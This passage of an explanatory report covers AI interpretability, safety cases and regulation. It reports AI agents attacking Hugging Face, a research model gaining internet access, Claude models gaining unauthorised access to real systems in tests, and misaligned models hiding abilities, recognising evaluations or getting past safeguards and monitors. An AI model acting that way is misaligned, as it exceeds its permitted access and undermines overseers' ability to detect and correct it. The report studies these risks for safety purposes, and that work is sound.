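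Neel Nanda, a member of that team, addressed Amodei's argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The case for inspection is that a deceptive AI could fake good behaviour much more easily than it could fake its internal processes. Nanda once accepted this argument but now thinks it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to inspection. Superposition and errors in the tools already prevent confident conclusions, even if the model hides nothing. The natural-language descriptions, for example, leave 20% to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained. Researchers can investigate any sign of deception they find, but if they find none, they still don't know what the unexplained part contains.

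Nanda still wants inspection as one safeguard among several. Like any second check, it helps less if the dangerous models that pass behavioural tests also tend to pass inspection. Nanda doubts that even inspection and behavioural tests together can give high reliability, which the essay roughly defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but cautions that large numbers of AI researchers could change the field in ways that are hard to predict.

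### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several groups challenged the assumption that researchers must untangle a network before they can read it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a computation through ordinary neurons takes about as few parts as tracing it through an autoencoder's features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, which the essay calls a misreading.

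Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures result from growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

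Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

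These findings remove one reason for pessimism, since a researcher can study the network itself instead of an imperfect copy. Understanding the whole network is still a huge task. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if even 2% of the halves were unexplained, some 65,000 would remain. A single answer can also involve many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of activations in one model and raise its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

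Another objection is that a description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail in unexpected situations where it hasn't been tested. The field's founders wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in those situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Early practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though using neurons requires no labels. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Part of that work compared each altered model with its original, but an outside auditor may not have the original.

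### Do explanations help people rely on a system?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by the decisions those methods make possible. A good explanation would make someone using a system's advice more likely to follow it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong.

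Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment in 2022 and early 2023. According to MDedge, they randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read case descriptions and diagnosed patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

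The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes clinicians who followed biased AI advice even though the accompanying explanations should have revealed the bias. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

The improvement with the standard model is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people judge advice. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes doctors follow it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They will follow 18 more correct answers and two more wrong ones, so their accuracy will probably rise. With a system that is usually wrong, the same explanation would do harm. A test has to include bad advice to show whether explanations improve people's judgement or only make them trust the system more.

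The study is several years old. Its explanations only marked what the model had responded to, so a doctor had to work out that bone density was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. Explanations in plain language might make that easier, though the invented details in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions could also mislead people.

More recent experiments have tested explanations on auditors, who are supposed to be suspicious. The AI agents did better when they could read descriptions of activations. The UK institute's blue team had the opposite problem to the clinicians. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying more on its probes, but it had no good way to know that at the time.

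## Safety cases and risk reports by developers

The blue team had transcripts, test scores and probe readings but no settled way to combine them. Engineers in hazardous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result, record or calculation can directly support each one, and they explain how this evidence supports the claims.

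British regulators did much to spread safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Britain began licensing nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants in writing. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Regulators had mostly told platform operators what equipment to fit and then inspected it. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that each operator instead work out what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions were enough. This became law in 1992, and a similar requirement for railways followed in 1994. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that now use safety cases.

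### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Its main claim is that when triage uses the tool, at most 1 in 200 urgent patients fail to get urgent care in time.

Nurses use the tool for a trial period, and doctors later review the records and identify 600 urgent cases, all of which received care in time. By the rule of three, the miss rate is at most 3/600, or 1 in 200, at the 95% confidence level. With one miss, the hospital would have needed about 950 cases to support the same claim.

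The trial is evidence about past patients. To apply it to future ones, the hospital needs three more claims:

| Claim | Evidence | A change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Future patients resemble those in the trial | Monthly figures on age, symptoms and language | A nearby children's hospital closes and its patients come here |
| The hospital runs the version it tested | A log of installed software | The supplier retrains the network |
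| Staff respond to alerts as they did in the trial | Weekly checks of response times | The hospital halves the number of nurses at night |

If the children's hospital closes, the claim about patient mix fails, even though the trial result is still correct and the software and staff are the same. If the tool misses 0.2% of urgent adults and 3% of urgent children, and children now make up a fifth of urgent cases, the overall miss rate is 0.76%, or about 1 in 130. The hospital can keep using the tool for adults and have nurses assess children without it until there is enough evidence about how it performs on them.

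The claim about staff depends on what counts as part of the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts they are responsible for. A supplier might include only the software, so an unanswered alert would not count as its failure. The hospital has to include the nurses, because the patient is worse off whether or not the supplier is at fault.

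Laying out the claims also makes it easier to notice a missing one. A tool that marks everyone as urgent would never miss an urgent case, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. Without one, nurses might stop responding to alerts. Someone must also decide whether missing 1 in 200 urgent cases is acceptable. With 4,000 urgent patients a year, that rate allows up to 20 misses, which may or may not be fewer than nurses would miss on their own.

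### From a hospital to a frontier model

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies write safety cases and that governments encourage this. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that the method transfers easily to AI. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe when people use it as intended under stated conditions. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will ask of it, and some users will attack it. Long argues that anyone who tries to write such a case soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about advanced AI.

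Developers can make a safety case easier to build by narrowing its claim. OpenAI's guidelines concern individual training runs, and Anthropic's reports concern a few kinds of catastrophe. A narrow case may be convincing on its own subject, but it does not support relying on the model for other purposes, such as medical advice.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required staff to measure dangerous capabilities during development and before release. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a release decision came too late to prevent the harm.

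OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed development, partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones.

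If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to pause, as it should be in a safety case. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls on internet access in August. A safety case that relied on those controls would have been wrong, and the incident would have shown which claim to correct.

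### OpenAI's guidelines

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

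Individual vetoes are stricter than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will spot it only half the time. In practice, reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run immediately. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings.

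OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". AI developers lack a theory that would let them forecast what a larger model will be able to do as reliably as aircraft engineers can calculate how a new wing will behave. Even in a careful and honest safety case, evidence about the last model is therefore weaker support for claims about the next.

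According to the November account, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

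McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes that a company with real authority of this kind should be able to point to a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI has used its power to stop, and it can give a number, since a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But its guidelines identify the reviewers by job title, so outsiders don't learn from them who approved a particular run.

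### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published long arguments about specific models. In October 2025 it released a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Full reports followed in February and August 2026.

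The main worry in this part of the reports is misalignment, when a model has aims or habits that its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic made eight claims, which amount to the following:

- The models probably do not have strong abilities that they hide.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
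- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and the risk that someone made a model misaligned on purpose is low.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. None of these is conclusive. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either the earlier models or the tests alone, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on either the experiments or the training analysis alone. It considers it "very unlikely" based on all four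 together.

Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the four grounds are. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is severely misaligned, and each ground alone would cut the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Four independent grounds would cut them to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. But Anthropic also relied partly on tests to judge the earlier models. If its tests cannot detect severe misalignment, the good record of earlier models and the good results of the current one are both misleading. At worst, all four grounds miss the same misalignment, and the probability is still 20%, as it would be with one ground alone.

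The safeguards are a weaker backup against this kind of misalignment than against others, so an error in the earlier claim would matter a great deal. Anthropic thinks they are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is severe, hidden and present everywhere.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That is a sensible reason to change a rating, because the incidents were evidence about both the models and how much Anthropic's earlier checks had missed.

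The August report lists several weaknesses. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale. Misalignment that appears only in some situations may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects. The report also lists evaluation awareness, which could weaken several of the claims at once.

Timing is another problem. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that delay long at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under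 monitoring. It argues that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated approval.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the newest assessment, for Mythos 5.2, as a list of changes from the previous one. This format saves work and draws attention to what is new, but any mistake in the older argument carries over.

### Which evidence each company relies on

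*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into categories that are useful for comparing the two companies. Empirical evidence comes from testing and observation, comparative evidence from benchmarks and other systems, expert-derived evidence from structured judgement, and mechanistic evidence from an explanation of how the model works.

| Kind of evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
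|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Alignment tests, attacks on its own security, monitoring of training | Alignment tests, monitoring of internal use |
| Comparative | Smaller runs before the largest one | Experience with earlier models |
| Expert-derived | A written dissent and senior reviewers' judgements | Judgements of how likely each failure is |
| Mechanistic | Detectors that read the model's internal activity | Readings of internal activity in alignment audits |

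Both companies depend mostly on tests and judgement. The entries in the last row are weak examples of mechanistic evidence, because a detector can pick up a warning sign even if no one can explain the computation behind it. The companies differ more in emphasis. Anthropic spends much of its argument on why a dangerous model is unlikely to arise, while OpenAI's guidelines concentrate on who checks a run and what would stop it. This is partly because Anthropic's document is an assessment and OpenAI's is a set of instructions for writing one.

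### Authors who look for support

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. The main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

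Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, so Leveson wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to change what their authors look for.

OpenAI's dissent directly answers Leveson, because the company pays someone to find faults. It will work best if the dissenter has enough time and access, and if finding a serious fault helps their career. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned soon after the company published the guidelines. According to Constantin, Robinson wrote that colleagues try to make good choices but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies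 to learn from the layers of backup and slow planning at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

### Developers who mark their own work

A company can miss failures in its own testing, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months.

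Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed another incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but if Claude fails to recognise a fault in its own behaviour, it could also miss that fault when reviewing the records.

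In Anthropic's defence, it published much of the damaging evidence itself. Its August report disclosed the eleven-month lapse that The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Developers also have to write at least the first draft of their safety cases and risk reports, because nobody else knows their systems as well. Oil companies write their own safety cases too, but a regulator has to accept them.

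The reviewer's access limits how much an outside review can help. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR saw an unredacted report and other materials. It found that the evidence was generally clearly presented but needed more analysis in places. The review of the August report was lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, which would make a favourable review more informative.

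### Confidence in the whole argument

Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of each of its four claims: the trial result, the patient mix, the software version and the staff response. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims always fail together, or as low as 80% if no two ever do. The hospital may have no data on how often the claims fail together.

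For a frontier model, the same uncertainty matters more because some claims are included in case others turn out to be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop a typical misaligned model. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1%. But if a model that can hide its misalignment from testers can also get past the safeguards, the risk could be close to 5%.

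Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these formulas and found that they can give implausible results. They advised against using them to decide whether to put a critical system into service until the formulas have been properly validated.

A safety case can be useful even without an overall estimate of risk. The hospital can still know that it must recheck the tool when it starts treating children, and OpenAI's staff can pause the runs that depend on a broken safeguard without first agreeing on how likely a disaster was.

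## What regulators accept in place of an explanation

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judge their own safety arguments, but a company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays or landing aircraft has to convince a regulator. Most rules in such fields were written before neural networks were common, so regulators have had to decide what to accept from a developer who cannot explain how the product reaches its answers.

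### Medicine: performance for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and it treats diagnostic networks similarly. A developer states the software's purpose and intended patients, then provides evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. The developer runs the tests, and FDA staff review them.

For most AI products, the developer shows regulators that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The evidence is often a test on stored scans that experts have labelled. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial such as MASAI because it cannot show, for example, whether radiologists become less careful when they use the software.

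An explanation can determine whether the FDA reviews a product at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that doctors can review the basis for its advice and so need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images is a device either way. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons will catch bad advice. Sarah Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because clinicians followed a biased model even when its explanations should have exposed the bias.

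Networks also change more often than most devices, and reviewing every retrained version would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the developer describes in such a plan how it will modify the product and assess each modification. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

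The details of a plan matter, because a limit on the loss from each update may not limit the total loss. Suppose a company may retrain its X-ray reader on images from new scanners as long as each version's sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. After five updates, the software could be 10 points less sensitive without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA first authorised would prevent this.

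After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports are a poor way to find a gradual loss of accuracy, since a tumour the software missed may look like any other missed tumour. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that covers a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative groups of patients and then watch for drift, a change in performance as patients or equipment change. The FDA later put the final version on the second of its two lists of planned guidance. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, although the law requires manufacturers to get devices authorised.

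### Aviation: every line of code needs a reason

Aircraft makers have to account for software in much more detail. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if the landing gear is still up below 500 feet. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the warning system, then into a more detailed requirement for the program, and finally into a line of code that compares the altitude with 500. An inspector can follow the chain down to check that nobody forgot the warning, or start from any line of code and trace it back to find out why it is there. Code that serves no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody intended.

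A network that finds the runway in a camera image breaks this chain. The top-level requirement is still clear, but the network has thousands of weights, and nobody can say which requirement a weight of 0.38 serves. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the designer cannot derive detailed requirements that describe the network, and so cannot check that they cover the requirements above them. In a separate research plan, the FAA calls such detailed tracing infeasible for many AI technologies.

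Developers of the most critical aircraft software also have to show that their tests ran every line of code. The program that runs a neural network is mostly a loop of multiplications, so testing it on a single image can run nearly all of the code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network handles other images.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes replacing tracing inside the network with "learning assurance". It defines this as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. Requirements for the whole system still work in the usual way, but for the trained part, inspectors look at the data, the training and the tests.

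The developer first defines the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway. The data must be correct and represent those conditions. After training, the developer tests the network on separate data, then again on the aircraft's own computer, where rounding and other changes could alter its outputs.

Covering the conditions with test images is hard. Suppose engineers divide each of six conditions, such as distance, visibility and time of day, into five bands. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If 100,000 test images are spread evenly, each combination gets about six. Even if the network gets all six right, its failure rate in that combination could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Engineers can argue that the network will perform similarly in similar combinations, but that is an assumption about how it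 generalises.

EASA's objectives include generalisation bounds. The agency admits that some of the methods it expects developers to use are still immature, including those for bounds on networks trained without labelled examples.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits where developers can use neural networks. Aviation authorities grade each function by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no safety effect). In its 2024 guidance, EASA said that it would at first accept networks only at level C or below if they were trained on labelled examples, and only at level D if they were trained without labels. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, also sets the limit at level C, and it excludes systems that keep learning in flight.

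EASA stops at level C because experience is limited and accepted methods are lacking at the higher levels. The rule of three suggests that this is about the right limit. For large aircraft, the usual target for a level C failure is at most about one in 100,000 flight hours. Testers could support that figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft would fly in a year at 3,000 hours each. The target for level B is a hundred times stricter and would take 30 million hours. Neither estimate is reliable if the test flights are unlike later ones.

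Explanations play a smaller part in this scheme than tracing did, and their content depends on who needs them. An engineer or accident investigator may want details of how the network works, while a pilot needs something useful within seconds. EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and it asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. One example would be a conventional program that takes over when the network's output looks implausible.

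EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. A good check on the output reduces the need to explain how the system works, as it does with machine-checked proofs.

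### The FAA's gradual approach

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks, because the regulations require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The guidance on how to show this falls short. The agency proposes extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It wants companies to gain experience with small drones, experimental aircraft and less critical functions before they use networks where a failure could kill passengers.

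The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A company can test learned AI before release, monitor it in service and put each new version through the same process. Repeating the process slows updates, but it avoids relying on the old version's record, which is weak evidence about the new one. Nobody can test every version of a system that changes in flight, and the FAA treats such systems as a subject for research.

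The FAA's roadmap avoids the word "trust" and tells readers to treat AI as an algorithm, not a person. The FAA is concerned that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, and may be unsure who is responsible when it fails. The roadmap holds the designer responsible unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else.

Much of the European framework was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each branch of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human present. Until general standards are ready, the FAA is deciding project by project what evidence to require for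 aircraft systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Banking and "conceptual soundness"

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011, American regulators asked banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to check a model's "conceptual soundness" as well as its results. Validators looked for evidence that the method and the choice of variables made sense and were consistent with published research and sound industry practice. This is closer to a demand for theory than anything the FDA asks for when it reviews a diagnostic network.

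Good results alone were not enough. Suppose, for example, that a bank in 2006 had trained a model of mortgage defaults on a decade of rising house prices, and its predictions closely matched the records. A validator who asked why borrowers in trouble rarely defaulted might have learned that they could sell their houses at a profit. They could no longer do that if prices fell, and no test on that decade's records would have revealed the model's dependence on rising prices.

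The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness as a criterion but ties it less closely to theory. Checking a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while for others interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The regulators also expect banks to compare predictions with actual outcomes and to keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change.

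Of the two substitutes, an interpretability method is better than a comparison with a second model. In the mortgage example, an interpretability method might show that the model depends heavily on rising prices. A comparison with a second model trained on the same decade would probably show only that the two agree. The regulators do tell banks to consider what several models have in common, including data and assumptions, which is the right thing to check when models agree.

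The first check comes from the bank's own staff or a firm it hires. In their guidance, the regulators call for "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. This is similar to OpenAI's written dissent and has the same weakness, because the critic may work for the company. A bank that buys a model may not get the code or the training data, but the regulators still recommend that it learn about the design and validate the model.

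The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must use their general risk management to decide which controls suit those systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them. For now, banks have less detailed guidance for chatbots and agents than for the models they have used longest.

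### Road vehicles: comparison with a driver

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software in advance. NHTSA collects crash reports and can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did over Waymo's school-bus incidents. Regulators therefore get much of their evidence after the cars are on the road. States can also require permits, which is how California was able to bar Waymo from its freeways.

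European regulators require more before they approve a vehicle. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the maker of a fully automated vehicle has to show that it is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The approval authority examines the maker's safety argument, audits how the company manages safety and has the vehicle tested. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show through driving alone that its vehicle meets this limit. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Approval therefore has to rest largely on simulation, track tests and argument.

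Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a harder test than Waymo's published comparison with drivers in general, and it is harder to measure because crash records don't show which drivers are careful and competent. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

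None of these rules requires a maker to explain why its network recognises a pedestrian. Explanation matters more after a crash. European rules require automated vehicles to carry data recorders, and the British law provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. A recording can show that the network missed a pedestrian, which is often enough to identify the conditions in which the cars should stop driving. Finding out why the network missed the pedestrian, and whether it will miss others, may require methods of inspecting it that researchers are still developing.

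### Accuracy and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many sectors. It sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit, and separate duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official summary, says high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level. This is sensible in a law that covers both exam marking and robot surgery, but it leaves the hard decisions to technical standards.

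The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it, but they do not need to follow its computation. EASA warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a person with only two seconds to overrule a system that is nearly always right will seldom do it well.

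Developers check their own compliance for most high-risk uses outside regulated products. External bodies check some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices go through the inspections that already apply to them.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, partly because of a shortage of standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out by the time of that update. Developers who follow a harmonised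 standard are legally presumed to comply, so the missing standards would have told them what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

### General-purpose models

Accuracy is hard to define for a model with an open-ended range of tasks. The AI Act therefore requires developers of these models to provide documentation and, for the most capable ones, to assess "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models.

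A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework for managing serious risks, test their models against it, send the AI Office a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Developers who do not sign must show in some other way that they comply. As European Parliament Research points out, the code does not give signatories the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

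California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

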